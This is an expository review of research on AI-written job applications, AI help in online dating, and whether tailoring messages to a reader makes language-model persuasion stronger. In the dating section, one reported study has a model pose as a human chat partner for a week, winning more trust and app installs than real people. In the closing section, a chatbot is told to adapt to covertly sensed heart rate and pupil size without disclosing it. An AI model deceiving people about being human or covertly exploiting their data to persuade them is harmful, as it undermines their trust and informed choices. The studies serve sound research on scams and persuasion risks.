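Cui and colleagues found that workers rarely changed what the tool wrote, submitting over 75% of its letters within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44%. But workers may edit more when a job suits them, which would also improve their chances. Access to the tool seemed to raise the chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, though this estimate did not hold up in the researchers' robustness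 checks.

Better writing does not always make applications less useful. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in which software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar improved job seekers' chances of being hired without making employers less satisfied. Correcting errors may have made workers' abilities easier to see, whereas a tool that writes the whole letter can make a worker appear to understand a job they have barely read about.

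#### When AI helps employers choose

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, proposed a model of when AI makes applicants harder to tell apart:

quality of the pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

AI can make it harder or easier for an employer to tell an expert from a novice, depending on whose pitch it improves more. Suppose the expert's pitch scores 7 out of 10 without AI and the novice's scores 4. If AI adds 1 point for the expert and 3 for the novice, the scores become 8 and 7, and the employer can hardly tell the two apart. If it adds 2.5 and 0.5 instead, the scores become 9.5 and 4.5, and the choice gets easier.

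In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote pitches as job candidates or entrepreneurs, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. They wrote first without ChatGPT and then with access to it. Then 801 people with experience of hiring or investing estimated how likely each writer was to have relevant experience. These evaluators knew which writers had had access to ChatGPT.

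Access increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. It also made them 6% to 9% more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check. But the evaluators had little accuracy to lose. Across all pitches, they gave real experts an average chance of about 47% of being experienced and novices 43%. By the study's measure of error, answering 50% every time would have been more accurate. An experienced recruiter with a full application might lose more accuracy, or might notice things these evaluators missed.

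Evaluators judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when the writers had access to ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that experts, unlike novices, knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to direct ChatGPT well.

#### What replaces the letter

Employers on Freelancer.com turned to workers' reputations. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and hearing back from an employer grew 22% stronger. Reputation may be a poor substitute for the signal that used to work, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything else employers could observe about workers, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. That estimate depends on their economic model.

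Other employers have a language model read the applications. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, using 500 real CVs and ten job advertisements. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, and nine of them scored the letters from 1 to 10. The evaluators largely agreed about which candidates were strong, but they also favoured letters written by certain models. On letters alone, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and those by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, scored 0.53 below.

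When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Even so, in the worst combination of models, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letter. The evaluators' preferences came mostly from measurable features, such as readability and how closely the letter matched the advertisement. No human employer took part, so the study shows a risk in fully automated screening.

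### Whose idea of a professional voice

Anyone building a tool to make people sound more authoritative has to decide what authority sounds like. Just Not Sorry, a Gmail browser extension released in 2015, underlined phrases such as "just", "sorry" and "I think" as if they were spelling mistakes. Its makers presented it as a way for women to stop undermining themselves at work.

Critics objected that the tool treated a style associated with men as correct and encouraged women to adopt it. The underlined words are also useful. "Sorry to bother you" acknowledges that a request imposes on the reader, and "I think" can accurately convey how sure the writer is. If readers take such words as signs of weakness when women use them, the readers may be at fault, and the tool does nothing to change how they interpret those words.

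The practical reply is that someone applying for a job this week can't wait for employers to become fairer. The result for writers from non-English-speaking countries gives this some support, because help with the expected style made their expertise easier to recognize, which is good for them and for the employer. But that result does not show that removing hedges would do the same for women, and a woman who sounds more forceful may face a different prejudice.

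Language models extend the problem to many more kinds of writers. Sourati and colleagues found that even neutral rewrites removed some of the cues to a writer's age and background. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, all eleven models wrote in a similar formal style and scored between 6 and 21 out of 100 for readability, where higher scores mean simpler text. Just Not Sorry underlined each word it flagged and let the writer decide whether to keep it, but someone who asks a model for a "professional" email gets a finished text and may not notice that the model removed an apology they meant.

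## Making a writer seem attractive in online dating

On a dating app, people decide whether to answer a stranger based on a few photographs and some lines of text. Daters practised selective self-presentation long before language models, by picking flattering photographs and rewriting their opening lines. AI can now write the lines and generate the photographs. But if the messages go well, the two people usually meet, and the writer then has to talk without its help.

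### How dating assistants work

Some people paste a match's messages into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, or upload a screenshot of the conversation, and ask what to reply. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* describes "wingman" apps such as Rizz, Winggg and YourMove AI, which suggest replies to uploaded screenshots. People also ask chatbots what a match meant. Drafting and interpreting messages are the most common uses, according to the Associated Press (2026).

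Suppose a match writes, "Back from Wales. It rained for six days and I loved it." The user uploads a screenshot and asks for a playful reply that might lead to a date. The model could suggest:

> Six days of rain and no complaints? You'll have to teach me how, maybe over coffee.

The model has guessed from one message that the match enjoys being teased. The user can send the reply, change it or ask for another. If a user who hates the outdoors sends this reply unchanged, they hint at an interest they don't have.

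Tools that write dating messages are usually optimized to get a reply or a date. Rizz, for example, is advertised as giving responses "sure to impress your crush" (quoted in Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2025, *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*). A message can get a reply or a date even if the two people are badly suited.

Some tools leave more to the user than others. The dating app Hinge has a tool that encourages people to improve their profile answers but doesn't write them. Wingman apps write text for the user to send. Volar, an app that launched in late 2023 and closed in 2024, let people train an AI version of themselves, which flirted with someone else's AI before the two people spoke.

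It is unclear how much daters edit a model's suggestions. On Freelancer.com, workers submitted most of the AI tool's letters within a minute, and a dating message is even quicker to send. Daters may take more care, though, because they hope to meet the reader.

### How many people use them

In surveys, the share of people who report using language models for online dating ranges from about a fifth to just over half. The surveys come from dating companies and a technology industry association, all of which have a commercial interest in the subject.

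The dating company Match surveys US singles every year. One edition, with 5,000 respondents, found that 6% had used AI in their dating lives, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Releases 13th Annual 'Singles in America' Study*. A year later, in 2025, the figure was 26%. Match called this a 333% increase, which is correct, but the percentage is so high largely because the starting figure was low. Global Dating Insights' *Use of AI in Online Dating Surges 300%* reported that nearly half of Generation Z singles had used AI for tasks such as improving a profile, writing messages or screening matches.

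In Germany, the industry association Bitkom polled 1,006 people in early 2025. Among those who used dating platforms, 19% had used AI-generated text in a chat and 18% had used AI to create or improve profile pictures, according to The Star's *Is using AI in online dating helping or harming the search* (2025).

The highest figure comes from Arrows, a matchmaking company that surveyed 1,008 US singles in February 2026. Global Dating Insights' *Arrows Survey* reported that 54% had used AI for some part of dating. Women were more likely than men to use it to analyse chats and get advice (52% against 39%), while men were more likely to use it for pickup lines (41% against 27%). The 54% includes people who only planned a date or polished a profile, so the share who used AI to write messages to a match is probably lower.

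Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* reports a survey of about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39. 47% viewed AI in romantic contexts negatively, but 64% could see it helping their own dating. The most popular tasks were keeping a conversation going and building a stronger profile, each chosen by 27%. Match Group owns Tinder and Hinge, so it gains if people accept AI features in dating apps.

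### Do AI-written messages work better?

*Hey Siri, Help Me Get a Date* (Caplan, 2026) describes an experiment by David Roaché and Lindsey Hicks of Christopher Newport University. They had 168 adults produce a message asking someone on a date by having AI write it, editing an AI draft or writing their own. Independent judges rated the AI-written messages as more effective, friendlier and more explicit than the human-written ones. Edited AI drafts also did better than messages people wrote alone. When the researchers accounted for readability, the AI's advantage appeared among messages of average and high readability.

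One participant's own message asked the reader out to dinner that weekend and offered to pay. An AI-written message said that the sender had been thinking about getting to know the reader better, then suggested coffee or dinner. The AI's message stated the sender's interest directly, while the participant's only implied it. This probably helped the AI message's rating, because Roaché defined effectiveness as letting a person know that someone wants to spend time with them, whether or not that person would accept.

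AXE, a brand of men's body spray, commissioned a test that came closer to measuring replies. A dating coach, a chatbot and an ordinary man in his twenties each wrote pickup lines and date requests, and 1,000 women aged 18 to 30, who didn't know who had written them, chose the ones they would answer. The coach got a positive response from 68%, the chatbot from 60% and the young man from 48%, according to Global Dating Insights' *AXE Study*. The test included only one ordinary man, so the result could easily have been different with another.

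Any advantage may also shrink as more people use the same tools. *Originality in online dating profile texts*, which did not study AI, found that daters thought the writers of original profiles were more intelligent and had a better sense of humour, which made them more attractive. Language models tend to make different people's writing more alike, and a line will seem less witty to a dater who has already received similar ones from other matches.

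Scientific American reported that no study had tested whether AI gets people more dates. AI users in the Arrows survey reported 107% more first dates over the past year, according to Vice's *AI Flirting or Digital Catfishing?*, but this doesn't show that AI got them the dates, because people who date a lot have more messages to write and so more reason to try AI.

### Closeness to a match who may be an AI

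Szczuka and colleagues tested whether people feel closer to a match they believe is human. In June 2023 they recruited Canadians and Germans to try what they described as a new matchmaking algorithm. Participants answered ten personal questions from the "36 questions to fall in love", then read the answers of their supposed perfect match. The researchers told some participants that the match was a person and others that it was an AI. Both groups read the same answers, which ChatGPT had written.

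Participants showed how close they felt by choosing one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles. They also rated their interest in love, friendship, sex and intimate interaction with the match, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score. The analysis covered 307 people.

| Average rating | Told the match was human | Told the match was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness (1 to 7) | 4.11 | 3.85 |
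| Intimate interest (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.00 |
| Liking of the answers | 5.39 | 5.09 |

The label had no statistically significant effect on closeness or intimate interest. How much people liked the answers predicted both, whereas loneliness, age and attitudes to AI did not.

This is weaker evidence against an effect than it may seem, because the main analysis adjusted for how much people liked the answers, which the label itself may have changed. People who thought the match was an AI liked the answers 0.30 points less, and each point of liking went with about one point of closeness, which would account for the whole 0.26-point difference in closeness. Without the adjustment, the difference is still small enough to be chance, but the published averages and spreads also allow for a human advantage of about 0.6 points. The researchers also excluded 192 people, out of 543 recruited, for misidentifying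 the match as a person or an AI.

The group who believed the match was human is the better guide to dating assistants, because the people who use them are human. Its members felt moderately close to a fictional person whose answers ChatGPT wrote. The experiment had no human-written answers, so we can't tell from it whether ChatGPT did better or worse than a person would have. Kleinert and colleagues' comparison, which was not about dating, suggests that a model can do better.

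### AI-generated profile pictures

Long and colleagues used Remini, a photo app, in a preregistered experiment with 817 US adults. The app can train a model on at least eight pictures of someone and then generate new ones with different clothes, hair or surroundings. The researchers chose professional-looking stock photographs of 12 people and generated a similar portrait of each. Each participant rated three pictures, either real or generated, with captions crediting either an AI tool or a photography company. Some captions were false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the caption.

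| Rating | Effect of a generated picture | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Photo quality (1 to 7) | +0.21 | −0.15 |
| Social attractiveness (1 to 9) | +0.11, not significant | −0.02, not significant |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 9) | +0.12, not significant | −0.05, not significant |

The social attractiveness score combined ratings of how attractive, likable and warm the person seemed, so it did not measure whether anyone wanted to date them. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 0.3 points in how people saw the person, but may have missed smaller ones.

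Generated pictures could matter more on a dating app than in the study by Long and colleagues. Many daters would otherwise use a selfie, which is easier to improve on than a professional portrait. Daters can also choose the most flattering generated picture, whereas Long and colleagues chose ones that resembled the real pictures in composition and expression. However, the more flattering the picture, the more likely a match is to notice the difference when they meet.

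Participants who said they knew little about AI gave lower ratings to labelled pictures and the people in them, while those who said they knew a lot gave higher ones. This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated their own knowledge after seeing the pictures.

### A week of messages

People who match on an app may write to each other for days before meeting. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied trust over a similar period as part of their research on romance scams. They had 22 volunteers text with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was a language model. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic, and the researchers revealed the deception at the end.

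After the week, volunteers filled in three standard questionnaires about each partner. The first measured emotional trust and how reliable the partner seemed, the second measured trust in online communication, and the third measured how connected the volunteer had felt during the conversations. The researchers averaged the scores into an overall trust score and compared each volunteer's ratings of the two partners.

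The model scored higher on overall trust (p = 0.007), emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the partners were equal. The model also had higher average scores for reliability (p = 0.076) and online trust (p = 0.085), but these differences could more easily be due to chance.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the human with 18% (about four). This comparison is less reliable than the questionnaires because the model recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and they gave different reasons for installing them.

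Volunteers described the model as a good listener and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs. Someone who was attracted to the volunteer might have been as attentive as the model. The sample was small and came mostly from a university community, and ten other people dropped out. Even so, the volunteers trusted the model, which shows that a week of warm messages is poor evidence that a match is who they seem to be.

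### The "Cyrano effect"

In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the eloquent Cyrano writes love letters that the handsome, tongue-tied Christian passes off as his own. Lennart Ante (2026) used the name "Cyrano effect" for what happens to trust when AI separates the author of a message from its sender. Constructor University's *Love at first prompt?* describes Ante's interviews with 45 dating app users, of whom 23 had used AI to help write profiles or messages and 22 had suspected or confirmed that a match had done so.

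Most of the AI users did not think they were cheating. One woman said she was "great in person but terrible at texting" and used AI to translate thoughts she already had. A non-native English speaker wanted matches to judge personality rather than phrasing. Ante calls this "prosthetic authenticity", meaning that the writer feels the AI helps them express their real self. Other users saw early dating as a numbers game and wanted to get through the messages quickly, according to Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. (Ante co-founded the lab.)

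Recipients used words such as "violated" and "duped". One man had fallen for the way a woman expressed herself, then learned that AI had written her messages. The defence that the AI was a translator is weak in his case, because he was attracted to the wording itself. It is stronger for the non-native speaker, whose matches could still learn what that person thinks and likes. Collins reports in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that people judge AI use most harshly in love letters, apologies and wedding vows, which also suggests that romance is a sensitive case.

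Some recipients began looking for signs of AI, such as generic compliments or unnaturally fast replies. Some slipped in a typo or slang to see whether the match would copy it. These tests are likely to wrongly flag people who write well without AI. In a 2024 study cited in a Scientific American article, people distinguished human-written news excerpts from AI-written ones with only about 57% accuracy. The same article reports a survey by the security company Norton, in which six in ten dating app users believed they had encountered an AI-written conversation. Because people detect AI text so poorly, the survey is a better measure of suspicion than of actual AI use.

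Ante's interviews explain why people react as they do, but not how common each reaction is. Ante recruited participants from online dating communities, and the recipients had all noticed AI use or thought they had, so the interviews left out people who never suspected it and had no reason to feel betrayed. Ante also did not pair users with their own matches, so users and recipients may have been describing quite different behaviour, from correcting a sentence to sending weeks of AI-written messages.

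#### The first meeting

AI users told Ante that they dreaded first dates because they would have to be as witty and confident as their messages. One compared it to cramming for an exam about a fake version of himself. Some dates went badly because the person could not match the impression the messages had made.

The hyperpersonal model would predict some disappointment even without AI, since people idealize those they know only through text. But someone who picks a funny reply from a list may not be able to think of one, unlike a dater who spends an hour writing their own. The woman who was better in person than by text had less reason to worry, because her matches might have found her better company than her unaided messages suggested.

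According to Caplan, Roaché also warns that AI-written texts can lead to disappointment in person, and advises people to edit the drafts until they sound like their own writing. This seems sensible, although the experiment only collected ratings of the messages and didn't test what happened on dates. Editing the style also wouldn't correct misleading content. For example, the user who replied to the message about Wales could make the joke sound more natural but would still have to admit to hating the rain.

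## Whether tailoring a message to its recipient makes it more persuasive

Suppose supervisors grant 50% of the extension requests that students write themselves and 65% of those that a language model tailors to the supervisor. The difference may arise only because the model writes clearer requests than students do. If supervisors would also grant 65% of the requests that the model wrote without knowing who would read them, tailoring did not make the requests more persuasive.

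To find out what tailoring adds, researchers have to compare a tailored AI message with an untailored AI message of the same quality. Many experiments instead compare the tailored message with one written by a person, which shows whether the model is more persuasive than a person. Others compare it with a message tailored to the wrong kind of reader. This can show that a well-matched message is more persuasive than a mismatched one, but a message written for everyone might be more persuasive than both. Dalmiere and colleagues tailored all of their models' arguments to the reader, so their experiment can't show what the tailoring contributed.

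One of the most cited successes of AI persuasion is a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with a language model about a person's own conspiracy beliefs weakened those beliefs by about 20% (cited in Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*). Answering people's own reasons evidently can work. But the control group talked to the model about something unrelated, so the experiment doesn't show that doing so works better than a good standard rebuttal.

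In principle, knowing about the reader should never make a message less persuasive, because the writer can ignore the information. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, therefore argues that asking which kind of tailoring works best, and by how much, is more useful than asking whether tailoring can work. In practice, a model told to use a profile will not ignore it and sometimes uses it badly.

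### Ads matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people, using messages that early GPT models wrote for readers with particular psychological traits. One prompt asked for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants marked on an 11-point scale which of the two ads they found more effective, and took a personality test.

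In the first test, with 120 people, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average favoured the ad aimed at extraverts by 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 in a repeat with 471 people. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Exercise messages matched to people's motives, such as achieving gains or avoiding harm, had no statistically significant advantage.

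Most of these results concern perceived persuasiveness. One experiment also asked people how much of $100 they would donate to politicians who used different arguments. A person one standard deviation more liberal than average was willing to give about $2 more to a politician who used liberal arguments instead of conservative ones. Both the iPhone and the donation tests compared a tailored message with one meant for the opposite kind of person, so an introvert who prefers the quiet ad to the exuberant one may still like a good general ad better than either.

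Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, made a similar comparison with political ads and found a much smaller effect. They had ChatGPT rewrite real Facebook ads for people high or low in openness, chose the ten pairs that differed most, and asked about 800 people in the UK to rate the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and ad lowered the rating by about 0.03 points. With the older GPT-3, the effect was even smaller and not quite statistically significant.

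Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects can matter when elections are close. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match pushed 2,490 of every 100,000 readers past the midpoint of the scale. But the scale measures how persuasive people think an ad is, so someone who crosses the midpoint has not necessarily changed their vote.

### Debates with a person or GPT-4

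Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured attitude change in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people each debate one question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, for about ten minutes. They assigned each person a random side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

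The paper's two best-known figures, 81.2% and 64.4%, both compare tailored GPT-4 with a human opponent who had no personal information. People who debated tailored GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards. For example, if 30% of people who debated a human ended above a given point on the agreement scale, about 44% of those who debated tailored GPT-4 would.

The 64.4% figure is the same result expressed differently. When tailored GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644). This doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64.4% of its opponents. In the other three conditions, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue, so part of tailored GPT-4's lead came from avoiding that shift.

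Untailored GPT-4 also had 21.9% higher odds than humans, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Tailored GPT-4 therefore had 48.7% higher odds than untailored GPT-4 (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487). The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error and put the p-value at 0.07. The 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher odds, so the experiment was too small to rule out either that tailoring did nothing or that it more than doubled the odds.

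GPT-4's writing style, as the researchers measured it, was much the same with and without the personal information. If tailoring helped, it probably did so through the choice of arguments. GPT-4 had little room to tailor its messages, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate.

### Experiments with an untailored AI message

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured the difference more precisely, with 8,587 American participants. They had GPT-4 write each person in the treatment groups a message of about 200 words supporting a political position. For the tailored messages, they gave GPT-4 between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, occupation, religion and party, and told it to use them without mentioning them. For the untailored messages,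 they told it to persuade "a person". Another group read messages tailored to incorrect facts about them.

The table shows how much more each group supported the position than a control group that read nothing, in percentage points.

| Issue | Tailored | Untailored | Falsely tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
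| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages were slightly less persuasive than the untailored ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. On China and NATO, they were clearly less persuasive. Each additional fact GPT-4 had about the reader made its messages more persuasive by an estimated 0.13 points, which could be chance.

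Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may depend more on the policy than on the reader. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what different groups believe, or treated everyone in a group as its typical member. Zhong and colleagues' later findings on stereotyping support this last explanation. For example, a 30-year-old churchgoing Democrat who gets an argument written for the average churchgoing Democrat may find that it doesn't quite fit their views.

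In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also compared tailored with untailored messages. They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 people, and another on teachers' political views in the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to persuade participants with an untailored message, a tailored message, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that invited them to find their own reasons to change. All four changed attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the untailored message.

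The researchers could reliably detect differences of two points or more, so they may have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring. They also had another model summarise each text's main argument in one sentence. The tailored and untailored texts differed in wording, but their main arguments were largely the same. The researchers welcomed this because it meant that better arguments in one group could not explain the results. It also means the experiment mostly tested whether people respond to different presentations of the same case.

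#### How large 0.43 points is

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments on political persuasion included three ways of tailoring a conversation. They put the participant's starting position and explanation of it into the model's prompt. They fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine other facts about the participant, such as age and party. They also trained a reward model to use all this information when choosing the most persuasive reply.

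Tailoring added an average of 0.43 percentage points of attitude change across all methods and experiments (95% interval: 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment.

A plain prompt to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points. Tailoring's 0.43 points would increase that by about 5%. The facts-and-evidence prompt added 2.29 points, more than five times as much as tailoring. Each factual claim added about 0.30 points, so tailoring had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims.

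Tailoring could have a large effect on a few people even if its average effect is small. The average would be the same if tailoring moved one person in 23 by an extra ten points and had no effect on the rest. A campaign that could identify those people in advance would benefit more than the average suggests, but nobody has shown how to find them.

The untailored conversations were also partly tailored, because a model without a profile still responds to what the participant types. If someone objects that energy bills are too high, it can answer that objection without knowing their age or party. The 0.43 points are therefore what a profile adds to a conversation that already responds to the person. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from a profile in single messages, where it could matter more because the model has no reply to work with.

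### What a wrong fit costs

Caffier and colleagues compared tailored, untailored and falsely tailored messages by asking people to donate real money. In two experiments, 658 and 642 Americans read six social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Tailored posts were written for the reader's group, one of 24 defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Falsely tailored posts went to people unlike the intended reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might get a post written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

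In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than untailored ones. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for untailored posts and 11.0% for falsely tailored posts. Tailoring therefore gained about a quarter of a cent per post. All six charities competed for the same bonus, so a better post may have taken money from another charity instead of increasing the total.

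It is also uncertain whether the model's tailoring produced this gain. The second experiment reused the AI posts from the first but had new human writers, who wrote the tailored posts for people like themselves and could win a bonus for effective ones. The result may therefore have changed because the humans tailored better, or by chance. Caffier and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between human and AI writers in how much tailoring helped, but small differences are hard to detect.

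In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of the AI posts on a seven-point scale. Tailored posts scored 4.93, untailored posts 4.94 and falsely tailored posts 4.55. The 0.38-point gap between tailored and falsely tailored posts came entirely from the harm done by a mismatch, but without the untailored posts for comparison, it would look like a benefit of matching the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts' averages show the same pattern.

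| Result | Tailored minus falsely tailored | Tailored minus untailored |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change, Hackenburg and Margetts (points) | +1.71 | −1.37 |
| Ratings of AI posts, Caffier and colleagues (1 to 7) | +0.38 | −0.01 |
| Donations, Caffier and colleagues' second experiment (% of bonus) | +2.7 | +2.6 |

Neither difference in Hackenburg and Margetts' row is statistically significant, and the donations row includes human-written posts. Still, the table helps explain why Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues found benefits where Hackenburg and Margetts did not. An ad for extraverts can put introverts off, which alone would make matched ads look better than mismatched ones.

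Senders have reason to be careful with guesses about a recipient, because a mismatched message can be less persuasive. If a model is often wrong about the recipient, a plain message may do better than a tailored one.

#### Ratings and changed minds

The studies also differed in that some collected ratings and others measured attitude change. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which self-reported persuasion correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41. Ratings are therefore informative, but this correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation, so a small difference in ratings is weak evidence of a difference in attitudes.

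Persuasiveness ratings can also miss an effect on behavior. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, tailored posts raised more money than untailored ones, even though readers did not rate them as significantly more persuasive.

### The style that suits the subject

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, examined why matching ads to personality works in some studies and not others. They ran three experiments with a total of 618 people in China. As in Matz and colleagues' tests, participants compared two GPT-4 messages, one written for people high in a trait and one for people low in it.

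In the first experiment, GPT-4 could choose what to write about, and matching worked for only one of four combinations of trait and subject. The researchers noticed that the messages differed in content as well as style. When advertising a smartwatch to people low in openness, GPT-4 described health monitoring, calls and payments. For people high in openness, it called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it did. Most people buy a smartwatch for its functions, so readers high in openness may have liked the style of their ad but found its argument weaker.

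In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 which features every message had to mention. Both ads had to include mobile payment, for example, but GPT-4 could describe it as a light touch at a café corner or as a convenient way to handle everyday shopping. Matched messages were now more persuasive in nearly all cases, with effects of about 0.3 to 0.45 standard deviations. In the third experiment, which covered five more topics, they were more persuasive on 16 of 18 measures.

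#### When most readers like the same version

Xu and colleagues also found that readers tended to prefer the same version of a message whatever their personality. They liked sociable ads for a music festival, warm appeals for disaster relief, and responsible-sounding messages about flu vaccination. The researchers call these preferences topic stereotypes, meaning shared expectations about how people should talk about a subject.

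These preferences were sometimes stronger than the effect of matching. Readers as a whole preferred the extravert's festival ad by at least 0.65 standard deviations. The largest difference between people high and low in any trait was 0.68, which would put introverts about 0.34 below the average reader. Introverts therefore probably preferred the extravert's ad too, though less strongly, so a system that sent them a quieter ad to match their personality would be sending the one they liked less.

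This could explain why a good untailored message is so hard to improve on. A model with no information about the reader will probably write in the usual style for the subject, which may be the style most readers want. Xu and colleagues had no untailored messages, so they did not test this. Their participants also rated the messages side by side, which makes differences in style easier to notice than in an inbox.

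The student's email to Lindqvist also has a topic stereotype, since most supervisors probably expect an extension request to be brief and polite and to give a reason and a new date. A model could follow that convention without a profile of Lindqvist, and departing from it to suit a guess about his or her personality might make the request worse.

#### The phone ads

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that the effect of matching an ad to someone's personality depends on the trait. They had GPT-3.5 write one-line ads for an invented phone, aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. On a five-point scale, people high in openness rated the ad meant for them 4.14, compared with 3.71 from other people. People high in neuroticism rated theirs 3.84, compared with 4.00 from others, but this difference was not statistically significant. An ad that plays on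 someone's worries may make them uneasy about the product.

The result for openness may not be due to matching either. The study compared different people who saw the same ad, and people who enjoy new things may simply like phone ads more. Showing both groups an untailored ad would have settled this.

In a second experiment with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues dropped tailoring and had models write ads based on general principles, such as expert endorsement or popularity. Participants preferred the AI ads to human ones 59.1% of the time, whereas the tailored AI ads in the first experiment had roughly matched human ads (51.1% against 48.9%). The improvement may not be due to dropping tailoring, because the second experiment also used newer models, added AI-generated images, and let one of the researchers choose the best version, and any of these could account for it.

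### What the sender knows about the reader

Teeny and Matz objected to the null results, arguing that Hackenburg and Margetts used simple demographic facts when psychological traits would have worked better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their experiment did not rule out a benefit from AI tailoring. But they replied that age, race and party have a large influence on political attitudes, and that political campaigns can get this information but rarely have voters' personality scores.

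A campaign or an individual sender could have a model estimate personality instead, but the estimate would be much less accurate than a questionnaire. Suppose that matching an ad to a reader's true extraversion has an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, as in Matz and colleagues' larger iPhone test. An estimate based on the reader's posts correlates with the true score at about 0.3, so matching the ad to that estimate would have an expected effect of about 0.09 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.29), assuming the estimate captures nothing else that matters to the reader.

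A sender who knows the recipient personally has much better information than a voter database or a personality estimate provides. The student may know that Lindqvist is travelling until Monday and hates long emails. The experiments did not test this sort of knowledge, which may be the most useful kind. It also lets the sender improve the request itself, for example by proposing Tuesday because Lindqvist is away on Monday.

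### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, studied whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it receives bodily signals that can reveal how a person reacts to an argument. They had 24 people talk to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors. Each participant had four conversations of six to eight minutes, and in each one the chatbot argued against an opinion the participant held.

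In two of the conversations, the chatbot received figures for how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. It was also told to infer the participant's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the signals nor these instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation.

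Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across all conversations, sensing was associated with 0.57 points more attitude change towards the chatbot's position, also on a seven-point scale. Participants moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

The effect of 0.57 points is equivalent to about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If it is real, it is more than twenty times as large as the effect Hackenburg and colleagues found for tailoring. But the estimate is imprecise because the study had so few participants, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 18 points on the same scale.

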